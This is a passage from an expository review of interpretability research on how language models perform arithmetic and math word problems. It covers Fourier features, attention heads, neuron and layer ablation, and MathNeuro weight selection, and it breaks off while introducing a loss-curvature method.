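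In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) had found similar periods in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on sums of numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They treated the scores that each layer gives to the possible answers as a mixture of slow waves, which rise and fall over a long stretch of numbers, and fast waves, which have periods of about 10 or less. They then removed one kind at a time.

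| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without the slow waves in the MLPs, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly fixes its last digit. Removing the fast waves from both lowered accuracy by 73 points, but removing them from each separately lowered it by a total of only 23, so each kind of layer can partly compensate for the other.

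### Working through 36 + 59

The sum 36 + 59 shows how the rotation account works. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees, so 36 sits at the position of 6, or 216 degrees, and 59 at the position of 9, or 324 degrees. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with period 2, the sum lands on the position for odd numbers, and on the circle with period 5, it lands on the position for multiples of 5. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 sits at 129.6 degrees and 59 at 212.4 degrees. These add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

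The circle with period 100 gives every number from 0 to 99 its own position, but the other circles are still useful because neighbouring positions are so close that a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The table below shows the cosine of each candidate answer's angular distance from 95 on each circle. It weights all circles equally, which real models need not do.

| Candidate | Period 100 | Period 10 | Period 5 | Period 2 | Total |
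|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 96 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 105 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The short periods easily rule out 96, but only the longest circle distinguishes 105 from 95, and only the line, which gives the overall size, distinguishes 195 from 95. A model that adds this way should therefore make errors that are multiples of ten. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in models that they prompted with four worked examples and did not fine-tune. Multiples of ten made up 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of the errors of Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals they could not examine, were multiples of ten.

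Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the same sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku using features, which are interpretable building blocks extracted from a model's activations, instead of raw neurons. They found that the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer from the approximate size of the operands. The other works like a lookup table, in which one feature becomes active when the operands end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers that end in 5. No step carries a one from 6 + 9 = 15, and the estimate only needs to be within about five of the correct answer. If the estimate is 92, the nearest number ending in 5 is 95, which is correct. If it were 89, the nearest would be 85, which is wrong by ten.

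### Whether these accounts conflict

Nikankin and colleagues argue that models use neither a general algorithm nor pure memorization, and regard the periodic features as only part of the mechanism. But Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a single algorithm for addition. Both teams studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

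These accounts differ largely in their level of detail. A neuron that is active for sums ending in 5 responds to one position on the circle with period 10, and a neuron that is active for sums between 80 and 110 responds to a stretch of the line or of the longest circle. Three such neurons could be enough to identify 95 as the answer to 36 + 59. Of the 31 numbers from 80 to 110, only 85, 95 and 105 end in 5, and a third neuron active from 90 to 100 would leave only 95. Anthropic's two paths fit this scheme, since the path for size resembles the range neurons and the slow waves, and the lookup path resembles the modulo neurons and the fast waves. Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe the activity of individual neurons in terms of the helices, so these are presumably many of the same neurons.

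Researchers still dispute how the model gets from the operands to the sum. The helix of the sum at the last position is strong evidence about what the MLPs produce, but weaker evidence that they produce it by rotation, since a set of lookup neurons, one for each pair of last digits, could write the same helix. The ablation results are consistent with both mechanisms. Removing some neurons would damage some sums more than others if the model used a collection of separate rules, but also if it carried out a rotation with many neurons, each tuned to certain angles. The two mechanisms should generalize differently, because a rotation works the same way for every pair of numbers, whereas a collection of rules can have gaps where the training data was thin.

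This dispute has limited bearing on localization, because on either account a few attention heads deliver the operands and late MLPs calculate the result. The exception is Zhou and colleagues' finding that attention determines the last digit. Their model was smaller and they had fine-tuned it on addition, so it may work differently. The prompts may also explain some of the difference. In "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", several tokens follow the second number. MLPs at those positions could calculate part of the result, and attention could then carry it to the last token. In "226 - 68 =", only the last token comes after both numbers, so no earlier position could do this.

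### Heads that matter and a division of labour

A language model's arithmetic can depend heavily on a single attention head. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, set each of the 1,024 heads of Llama-7B to zero in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. The intact model got 74.8% right. Zeroing a head lowered accuracy by 2 points or less for 976 of the heads, and by 10 points or more for only three. Zeroing the most important head, head 22 in layer 17, lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9% and on subtraction from 94.4% to 72.3%, but on division only from 51.4% to 48.2%. Division depended more on head 19 in layer 14; zeroing it lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 13.8%.

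Yu and Ananiadou argue that these heads store memorized one-digit sums. Llama-7B writes its answers digit by digit, and zeroing the main addition head did about as much damage when a digit required a carry (as in 15 + 37) as when it did not (as in 15 + 32). A head that fetches the operands would also explain this result, because the model needs the operands in both cases. The copying heads in Llama 3 make this explanation at least as plausible.

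Their comparative neuron analysis then looks for the neurons that depend on such a head. For each prompt, they measure how much each neuron's output raises the log-probability of the answer, once in the intact model and once with the head zeroed, and select the neurons whose contribution changes most. For "3+5=", the leading neuron is number 3,696 in layer 28, whose contribution drops from 0.82 to 0.13. The tokens it promotes most include "8", "eight", "VIII", and the German and French words for eight.

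Across all one-digit additions and subtractions, zeroing the top 99 neurons for each prompt reduced accuracy by 100%. Keeping those 99 and zeroing every other neuron in layers 17 to 31 reduced it by 3.9%. However, the neurons are selected separately for each prompt, using the model's own answer, so the 99 for 3 + 5 are not the 99 for 2 + 7. To find a fixed set, Yu and Ananiadou combined the top 500 neurons for each one-digit problem in all four operations, which came to about 5% of the neurons in layers 17 to 31. They removed the other neurons in those layers and trained a small number of added weights on two-digit problems. The pruned model reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for an unpruned model with the same retraining, 62.9% for the original model, and 17.1% for a model that kept an equal number of random neurons.

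The early layers, which this experiment left intact, seem to spread the work more widely. Among the 176,128 neurons in layers 0 to 15, Yu and Ananiadou identified 1,953 whose outputs turn into number or operator words after an attention layer transforms them. Zeroing these reduced accuracy by 53.9%, while zeroing the same number at random reduced it by 2.6%. Zeroing 10,426 neurons, chosen by a looser standard, reduced it by 68.4%. The model therefore uses few late neurons for a sum but a much larger group of early ones to read and prepare the numbers.

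In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested whether models that are good at arithmetic divide the work more clearly between attention layers and MLPs. They compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which gets 97% of small additions and 79% of larger ones right, with the ordinary GPT-2 XL, which gets 8% and 0%. After every attention layer and every MLP, they converted the residual stream at the last position into the token the network would predict if it stopped there. In GPT-NeoX, an operand was sometimes the top prediction after an attention layer, but never after an MLP. The right answer emerged only in the late layers, and for larger sums it became the top prediction only in the final layer. In GPT-2 XL, the predictions after attention layers and after MLPs were much the same, and operands appeared after both.

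Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the division of labour seems crucial for successful arithmetic. But they compared two models, one 13 times the size of the other, so they cannot separate the effect of the division of labour from that of other differences between the models. Their method also detects only what a layer's state expresses as a token. In 64% of cases it detected only one operand, and they suggest that the model treats this operand as the argument of a function while the other is present in a less explicit form. Swapping attention outputs between prompts gave firmer evidence that attention carries the inputs. Replacing the "+" information at the last position in layer 14 lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%.

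### Larger numbers, longer sums and multiplication

Most of these results concern one sum of two small numbers with a one-token answer, and the patching experiments generally leave out prompts that the model gets wrong. GPT-J adds numbers up to 99 correctly 80.5% of the time with Kantamneni and Tegmark's prompts, and adds numbers up to 300 correctly 23% of the time with the bare four-token prompt of Nikankin and colleagues. The different prompts may account for some of this gap, but GPT-J also seems to represent three-digit numbers differently. The component of its representation that grows steadily with the number up to 99 jumps at 100.

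Problems with three operands are harder still. GPT-NeoX correctly answered at most 12% of problems such as 75 + 16 − 48. GPT-J scored below 10% in Stolfo and colleagues' version of the test, so they fine-tuned a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on a few such problems. Its accuracy rose to about 40%, and the late MLPs, which had hardly affected its answers to these problems before, now had a clear effect. Two-operand circuits in the same kind of model evidently don't extend to longer sums without further training.

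The way a model splits numbers into tokens also limits the findings. A model that uses one token per number has to produce the whole answer at once, so a rule that places the answer between 150 and 180 is useful. A model that writes one digit at a time can treat each digit as a separate small problem, as Llama-7B does. Nikankin and colleagues expect that analyzing such models might lead to different conclusions.

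The evidence for localization is weakest for multiplication. In Nikankin and colleagues' test, Llama 3 8B gets 84% of products right, compared with 97% of sums, and its multiplication circuit needs 20 heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.90, while its addition circuit needs six. Disabling the most important head for multiplication in Llama-7B reduced accuracy by only 7 to 11%, and Yu and Ananiadou leave the reason open. All of these tests require one-token answers, which excludes most products of two-digit numbers, such as 36 × 59 = 2,124.

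The rotation account does not extend to multiplication in any simple way, because multiplying two numbers does not add their angles. A lookup table would still give the last digit, since 6 × 9 = 54 means that the product of numbers ending in 6 and 9 must end in 4. But a rough estimate of the product's size leaves far more candidates than a rough estimate of a sum does. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, the helix is the best of their compact descriptions for 'a − 23'. It does worse than the standard compression with equally many dimensions for multiplying by 1.5, integer division by 5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0, so some of the models' information about numbers must lie outside the helix.

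A model can learn to reuse addition circuits for subtraction. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add six-digit numbers, worked out its algorithm, and copied its heads and MLPs into a larger new model. They then trained the larger model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition, and it used the inserted circuits for both operations. The experiment is a proof of concept, since the model was trained only on arithmetic, and it doesn't show that general language models do the same.

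### Addition features in other kinds of text

Whether ablating the arithmetic parts would harm other abilities depends on what else those parts do. The number representations are shared, since the token "36" starts as the same embedding in a sum, a date and a street address. Zhou and colleagues found periodic features with periods of 2, 5 and 10 already present in these embeddings, which models learn from ordinary text. GPT-2 Small reached 53.95% accuracy when they trained it on addition from scratch. It reached 100% when they gave it fixed embeddings from a pre-trained model and trained the rest from scratch.

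Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first MLP of Llama 3 that are active for numbers above 100 or numbers ending in 8. Their activity depends only on the number token, so they probably respond to "108" in a sentence about a bus route just as they do in a sum.

The later layers are more specialized. Stolfo and colleagues compared arithmetic with factual questions, such as ones about capitals, and with a task that requires a number but no calculation, with questions of the form "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" The late MLPs at the last position accounted for 40.2% of the MLP effect on arithmetic, 8.7% on the number task, and 4.2% on the factual questions. In layer 19, they also compared the 400 most important units for each task. Sums in digits and sums in words shared 50% of these units, while arithmetic shared 22 to 23% with the number task and 9 to 10%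 with factual questions, the latter no more than chance. These units are the 4,096 entries of the layer's output vector, not neurons in the sense used here. Individual entries have no special significance, so the percentages are a rough guide. They suggest that the layers that calculate play little part in factual recall but some part in producing numbers in general.

The leading neuron for 3 + 5 promotes "8", "eight" and "VIII", so it is probably useful whenever the model is about to write the number eight, for instance when it counts or translates. If so, ablating it would remove part of the model's ability to write the number eight, in sums and elsewhere.

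The clearest case of reuse comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues found that the feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum, including academic citations. The year in a citation often follows from the volume number. If a journal published its first volume in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, and a model that has learned when the journal started can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. Such examples show that reuse happens, though not how often. Ablating this feature could therefore introduce errors into citations as well as sums.

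## Weights and layers that word problems depend on

Word problems require more than the circuits that add two numbers. Christ and colleagues looked for all the individual weights a model needs to solve these problems. Their method, MathNeuro, scores each weight by its importance for mathematical text and again for other text, then keeps the weights that rank high only for mathematics.

### How MathNeuro selects weights

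A weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the *j*-th input of neuron *i*. It has little effect if the weight or the input is close to zero, so the score multiplies their sizes:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j^k \rVert_2$$

Here $X_j^k$ lists the values that input *j* takes over the tokens of text sample *k*. Its norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, is large if the input is often strongly active. The score comes from Wanda, a method for shrinking models by deleting the weights that score lowest. MathNeuro looks at the other end of the ranking and has four steps:

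1. Run the model on *N* samples from a mathematical dataset, usually 500 from GSM8K, and score every weight in the attention layers and MLPs.
2. Do the same with samples from RACE, a test of reading comprehension, or MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
3. In each layer, list the K% of weights that score highest on mathematics and the K% that score highest on the other text.
4. Delete from the mathematical list every weight that is also on the other list.

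The invented example below has four weights, and the method lists the top two for each kind of text.

| Weight | Input norm, mathematics | Score, mathematics | Input norm, other text | Score, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | **1.8** | 4 | **3.6** |
| 0.5 | 6 | **3.0** | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | **2.0** |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.2 |

The mathematical list contains the weights 0.5 and 0.9, and the other list contains 0.9 and 0.4. MathNeuro removes 0.9 because it is on both lists, which leaves 0.5 as the only "math-specific" weight. The input to the weight 0.2 is five times as active on mathematics as on other text, but the weight is too small to make either list.

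Dividing a weight's two scores shows what the comparison measures. The size of the weight cancels:

$$\frac{S^{\text{math}}}{S^{\text{other}}} = \frac{\lVert X^{\text{math}} \rVert}{\lVert X^{\text{other}} \rVert}$$

MathNeuro's two scores for a weight differ only in the input norm, so the ratio between them is the same for every weight applied to the same input. Among these weights, MathNeuro selects those whose magnitude falls within a band. Smaller weights score too low for the mathematical list, and larger ones also make the other list.

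The scores don't measure whether a weight helps the model reach the right answer. An input could be active on GSM8K because the text is full of digits and equals signs, so the evidence that the selected weights matter for mathematics has to come from ablation.

### What their removal does

Christ and colleagues tested Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B and three versions of Llama 3. They tried eight values of K between 0.01% and 15%, set the selected weights to zero, and repeated each test five times with fresh samples. In all five models, GSM8K accuracy fell almost to zero, while accuracy on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as it did when they removed the same number of random weights. When they skipped the subtraction and removed the whole mathematical list, the models lost the other skills too.

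In Llama 3.2 1B, the method worked best with K at 15%. The selected weights made up 1.51% of the model with MMLU as the other text and 1.84% with RACE. Selections based on different random sets of at least 100 samples shared about 95% of their weights.

Removing the weights found with GSM8K also destroyed performance on MATH and two other collections of math problems, but it mostly spared performance on tests of everyday reasoning such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The result on MuTual, one of the spared tests, is uninformative because scores stayed the same whatever the researchers removed. The models were probably guessing on it from the start.

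### How much of the important machinery is shared

These percentages also give a rough measure of how much mathematics and reading depend on the same weights. With K at 15%, the mathematical list contains 15% of the scored weights, and 1.84% of the model's weights remain after the comparison with RACE. If both figures refer to the same total, about 12% of the list remains (1.84 / 15), and the other 88% is also among the weights that matter most for reading.

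The 15% and the 1.84% may be shares of different totals, however. MathNeuro scores only the attention and MLP weights, while Christ and colleagues give the 1.84% as a share of all the model's weights. Llama 3.2 1B has about 1.24 billion weights, including 263 million in its embedding table. If the 1.84% counts the table, 22.7 million weights survive from a list of 146 million (15% of the 973 million outside the table), so 16% of the list survives and 84% is shared.

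The method discards 84% to 88% of the top mathematical weights because they are also among the top weights for reading. With MMLU as the comparison, it discards 87% to 90%, but MMLU includes some mathematical questions, which could make mathematical weights look general. Two random lists of this length would share only 15% of their weights.

Part of the overlap comes from how the method scores weights. Both scores include the size of the weight, so a large weight makes both lists unless its input is much less active on one kind of text. The overlap also depends on K. Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, applied MathNeuro to Qwen3 4B with K at only 0.001%, which gives a list of about 40,000 weights. About 16,000 remained after the shared weights were removed, so the overlap was roughly 60%. The most important weights for mathematics thus seem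 more specialized than those further down the ranking.

### How selective the ablation is

Christ and colleagues report results for the best K, which makes it hard to judge how much the effect depends on K. Shomali and colleagues repeated the ablation on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B and published results for ten values of K. The table below shows some of their English results as *R*, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after ablation. Chance is 25% on RACE, which has four options per question, and 0% on GSM8K.

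| K | Llama 3.2 1B: GSM8K | Llama 3.2 1B: RACE | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.86 |

The smaller model does badly with K at 15%, the setting behind the 1.51% and 1.84% figures. Its accuracy on RACE fell by only 13.7% in relative terms, from 37.9% to 32.7%, but much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing, and the model lost 40% of its above-chance reading ability. With K at 0.5%, it lost nearly as much of its mathematics but only 6% of its reading ability. So the case for selective weights is stronger than the 15% setting suggests, and the set of those weights is smaller.

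The other weakness is that GSM8K requires a long written solution, while the tasks on which performance holds up are mostly multiple-choice questions, for which the model only has to rank the options. One of them, WikiText, measures how well the model predicts existing text. An ablation that impaired the model's ability to write long answers in general would produce the same pattern. Christ and colleagues did not test a non-mathematical task that requires a long answer, such as summarizing a document.

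Some evidence counts against this explanation. The researchers report that performance also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, although this means little if the intact models were barely above chance. In their examples of Llama 3.2 1B's output after the ablation, the model was asked how much money Betty still needs for a wallet, and it repeated a sentence about a 15-dollar gift from her grandparents until it reached its length limit. When asked for a medical diagnosis, it still wrote a coherent paragraph. This suggests the model can still write at length, but it is only one example.

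Formatting can also change a GSM8K score. When Shomali and colleagues removed the 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B, its accuracy rose by 19%, but by only 5% under a more lenient scoring rule that accepts a number in any format. They attribute most of the gain to shorter answers that followed the format of the worked examples and hit the length limit less often. For the two Llama models, the strict and lenient scores fell by similar amounts, so formatting doesn't explain their losses. With K at 1%, the smaller Llama model made plain arithmetic errors, such as "16 - 3 is 8".

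Christ and colleagues also don't test whether the selected weights are sufficient, either in the main text or in the appendices. The weights would very probably fail such a test, because the subtraction removes from the set those that mathematics shares with reading, and a mathematics-only model would need them too.

### Mathematical weights in four languages

If mathematical skill had its own components in a language model, the model should use much the same weights to solve a problem in English and in Hindi. Shomali and colleagues tested this by translating GSM8K and the comparison texts into German, French and Hindi and running MathNeuro separately in each language. They first removed the strongly quantitative subjects from MMLU so that mathematical questions would not count as general knowledge.

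The sets partially overlapped, and the overlap was well above chance in most layers. It peaked in the middle of the network and was lowest in the first and last few layers. The researchers suggest that early layers process the surface features of each language and that late layers specialize by language.

The chance level for random sets, *p* / (2 − *p*), changes here because each set is what remains after a subtraction. If the lists are independent and each contains a fraction *p* of the weights, *p*(1 − *p*) takes the place of *p*:

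$$\frac{p(1-p)}{2 - p(1-p)}$$

Independent lists would overlap by 0.5% by chance when K is 1% and by 6.8% when K is 15%. Real lists are not independent, because they all depend on the size of the same weights, so some of the overlap above chance is unrelated to mathematics.

English had the most selected weights, then German and French, then Hindi. This order roughly matches the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8K, which is 34% in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi. The researchers take this as a sign that the number of mathematical weights tracks ability. But the number also depends on how differently a model processes the two kinds of text in a language, and a model that knows little Hindi may process all Hindi text in similar ways.

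Shomali and colleagues also removed random portions of each set, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of weights removed. The skill therefore does not depend on a few weights within the set.

### Strengthening the selected parts

If certain weights support mathematics, strengthening them might improve mathematical performance. Christ and colleagues multiplied the selected weights by a constant between 1.01 and 1.1. Accuracy rose by a relative 4–17% on GSM8K and 5–35% on MATH, depending on the model, while RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed. The GSM8K gains amount to 3 to 6 percentage points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers out of 200.

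The researchers tried several constants and several values of K and reported the best, which makes the gains look larger than they would on new questions. Multiplying random weights by the same constant also helped some of the models. When Shomali and colleagues repeated the experiment, Llama 3.2 1B gained at most 9.7% in English, and the changes in the two larger models ranged from −1.4% to +2.4%. The corrected answers mostly kept the same reasoning and fixed the arithmetic. In one case, the model had added 204, 160 and 330 to get 734, and after the change it got 694.

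Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, used training instead of a constant. They had each model produce a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of GSM8K problems. They then looked for the token at which the incorrect solution went wrong. In one problem about absent pupils, a Gemma model had written "6 girls were absent, but". It went on to the right answer if the next token was "the" and to a wrong one if it was "no".

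To find the components that favour the right token, the researchers gave each MLP neuron, and each head's query, key and value parts, a switch that doubles its output. They trained the switches to widen the gap between the scores of the right and wrong tokens, and penalized each switch turned on. They then trained only the selected components for 50 steps. The table compares the results with training all components on the same data, and with LoRA, a standard method that trains small matrices added throughout the network.

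| Model | Original accuracy | Selected components trained | Share selected | All components trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 1.59% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 0.17% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 0.25% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 0.44% | 78.4% | 79.7% |

The largest gain from training selected components was 11.4 points, in Gemma 2 2B, where 1.59% of the components were trained. Training all of that model's components on the same data gained 12.1 points, and in the other models the two versions also differ by about a point or less. Choosing the components therefore added little, and the gains probably came from training on the decisive tokens. LoRA used different data, so its results are less directly comparable.

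Selecting components did not clearly protect other abilities either. In the experiments in the table, scores on MMLU, TriviaQA (a test of factual recall) and TruthfulQA (a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods) changed by at most 2 points, with or without the selection. In an earlier variant, which chose the decisive token less carefully, training all components lowered Gemma 2 9B's TriviaQA score by 4 points, while training only the selected ones lowered it by 0.4. Prakash and colleagues did not train a random selection of the same size for comparison.

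The percentages also count a head's query part and a single neuron as one component each. The selection in Gemma 2 2B included an average of about 4,000 of roughly 240,000 neurons, but it also included the query parts of 180 of the model's 208 heads. So a "sparse" 1.59% of the components can include the query parts of most of the model's attention heads.

### Layers that a model cannot lose

Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, ablated one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They set all the weights in a layer's attention heads and MLP to zero, so that the layer added nothing to the residual stream. They then tested each ablated model on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and TriviaQA.

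A few layers were critical for mathematics. Accuracy fell most without layer 23 in Qwen and without layers 15 and 18 in Llama, by 60–80% of the original accuracy. The worst loss on TriviaQA was 10–30%, depending on the model. The earliest layers matter for a different reason, since the models could not write coherent text without layer 1 in Qwen or the first two layers in Llama.

The critical layers stayed much the same after further training. For each family, the researchers compared the base model with three descendants: one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, and one trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The similarity held at every level of difficulty in MATH, which is good evidence that further training builds on what the base model already has. But the four versions in a family share their starting weights,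 so the experiment contains only two independent cases.

In two of the wrong answers, the model planned the solution correctly but got the division wrong. In the problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the model has to find how many hours she needs for 120 pages. Without layer 23, Qwen found that she reads 0.4 pages a minute but gave 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama found that a page takes 20/8 minutes but gave this as 4 minutes instead of 2.5.

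The Llama result fits the circuit that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, a close relative of this model, in which a head in layer 15 delivers the second operand and later MLPs calculate the answer. If the two models work alike, removing layer 15 would remove the head that delivers the second operand, and removing layer 18 would remove one of the MLPs that calculate the answer. Nepal and colleagues found that the damage from removing layer 18 came almost entirely from losing its MLP, while in layer 15 both the heads and the MLP contributed.

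The contrast with factual recall is less clear, because TriviaQA answers are short and mathematical solutions are long. Suppose that removing a layer makes each step 30% less reliable. Accuracy would then fall by 30% on a trivia question with one step, but by 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% on a problem with four. TriviaQA is also scored more leniently, since a response counts as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. These differences could explain why the losses are much larger for mathematics, but not why the losses are concentrated in particular layers. If they did, TriviaQA should show smaller dips at the same layers, and Nepal and colleagues found no critical layers for it.

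A better comparison would be a long task without arithmetic, such as following a chain of family relationships. If layers 15 and 18 were also critical for that task, they would be involved in multi-step reasoning in general.

Nepal and colleagues also looked for a change in the models' internal representations at the critical layers. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their vectors and measured how closely the groups at each layer matched those at the first layer. For mathematical text, the match dropped sharply between layers 20 and 25 in Qwen and between layers 13 and 18 in Llama, while for trivia it hardly changed. They suggest that the critical layers relate tokens of different kinds, such as numbers and operators. But they used only one prompt per task and describe the analysis as exploratory. They also note that the trivia prompt may simply contain fewer kinds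 of token.

### How even spread and critical layers fit together

Christ and colleagues found that the weights MathNeuro selects in Llama 3.2 1B are spread roughly evenly over its layers, and concluded that models distribute mathematical reasoning across layers. Nepal and colleagues concluded that it is concentrated in specific layers. The two groups studied different models, but their results would be compatible even in the same model.

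The even spread is partly a result of the method. MathNeuro selects the top K% of weights in *each* layer, so every layer starts with the same proportion of its weights, and layers can differ only in how many of these the subtraction removes. The top 15% of weights in the whole model could be spread much less evenly.

A layer can hold an ordinary number of mathematical weights and still be the only one that performs a certain step. For example, a model could have ten layers, each with 100 weights used only for mathematics. In nine of the layers, these weights do work that other layers can take over, while in the tenth they supply an operand that no other layer can. Counting the weights would show an even spread. Removing one layer at a time would show a single critical layer, because the other nine back each other up. Removing all 1,000 weights at once would destroy the model's mathematical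 ability, because the backups would be gone too.

McGrath and colleagues showed that models compensate for damage, which may be why Llama and Qwen usually still work after losing a single layer. The number of weights in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how much the model depends on that layer.

Removing MathNeuro's selected weights from one layer at a time would directly test whether the critical layer, layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, matters because of weights specific to mathematics. That would be the case if removing the selected weights from layer 15 did most of the damage that removing the whole layer does, but left reading intact. If the damage was slight, the layer would matter mainly because of weights that reading and mathematics share. None of these studies included that experiment.

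## Calculation and inference as separate abilities

A model can get a word problem wrong because it chooses the wrong operation or miscalculates. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao et al., 2025) separates these errors by posing GSM8K problems in several versions. In one problem, Weng earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. One version asks for her pay, and another asks only for the value of 12 × (50/60). Two more ask for the expression for her pay without its value, one with these numbers and one with letters in their place.

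When Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models had to answer without a chain of thought, they made fewer mistakes writing the expression than calculating its value. Averaged over four models with 7 to 32 billion weights, a chain of thought raised accuracy by 58.7 points on bare calculations, 17.6 points on writing expressions with numbers, and 6.7 points on writing expressions with letters. Cheng and colleagues conclude that low scores without a chain of thought mostly reflect weak arithmetic.

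However, the comparison is biased towards expressions, because a model writes an expression over many tokens, with a full pass through the network for each, but has to produce the value in very few. GSM8K solutions take two to eight steps, and GPT-NeoX could hardly add and subtract three numbers in one pass. Part of the gap therefore reflects how much a model can compute in one pass. That part is little evidence about whether choosing the operations and calculating use different components.

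### The order of events inside a word problem

Cheng and colleagues addressed that question by patching activity between simple problems in Llama 3 8B. To find where the model chooses the operation, they paired problems that had the same numbers but different verbs, such as "buys" for 5 + 3 and "eats" for 5 − 3. To find where it calculates, they kept the verb and changed the numbers. At the last position, attention brings in the operation at layers 13 and 14 and the operands at layers 15 and 16. The MLPs start calculating the result at layer 18.

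The researchers also copied activity from a problem in letters that required *x* − *y* into a problem that required 5 + 3. The answer shifted from 8 towards 2, so the model had subtracted the second problem's numbers. The representation of "subtract" therefore doesn't depend on particular numbers, and later layers can apply it to different operands.

This suggests that layers 15 and 18, which Nepal and colleagues found critical for GSM8K in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, matter for calculation, since the model chooses the operation slightly earlier. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) supports this with a test on 200 short problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing certain single layers damaged even this arithmetic, and the damage corresponded to the losses on GSM8K.

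The same experiments tested news summarization with XSUM. Summaries held up unless removing a layer made the model's text degenerate in general, which makes it less likely that the critical layers are needed for writing itself. But scores on HumanEval+, which asks for short computer programs, also fell severely when specific layers were removed. Most short programs need little arithmetic, so some of the critical layers may do more than calculate.

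Deciding which part of an expression to calculate first takes some mathematical reasoning but no calculation. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compares a circuit for this task with one for finding the value of expressions such as 2 × 1 + 3. Llama 3.1 8B got 99.8% of the ordering questions and 96% of the calculations right, but neither circuit could fully do the other's task. The circuit for writing the same expressions in words, without calculating them, also differed from the calculation circuit.

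The calculation circuit does not contain the ordering circuit, even though an expression's value depends on the order of operations. The researchers suspect that the models don't work through an expression in steps and may compute several terms at once. If so, the ordering circuit answers questions about order and plays no part in the calculation. The method may also explain the result, since the circuits come from paired prompts, which tend to hide components that two tasks share. The experiment does not extend to full word problems, because Llama 3.1 8B solved only 11.4% of them in this format.

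### Deleting the weight directions that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, damaged calculation while leaving most logical reasoning intact. They work at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and wanted to remove passages that a model had memorized from its training text. Their method relies on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. Near the end of training, a small change of size ε to the weights along some direction raises the loss by roughly

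$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\varepsilon^2$$

where κ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends along that direction.

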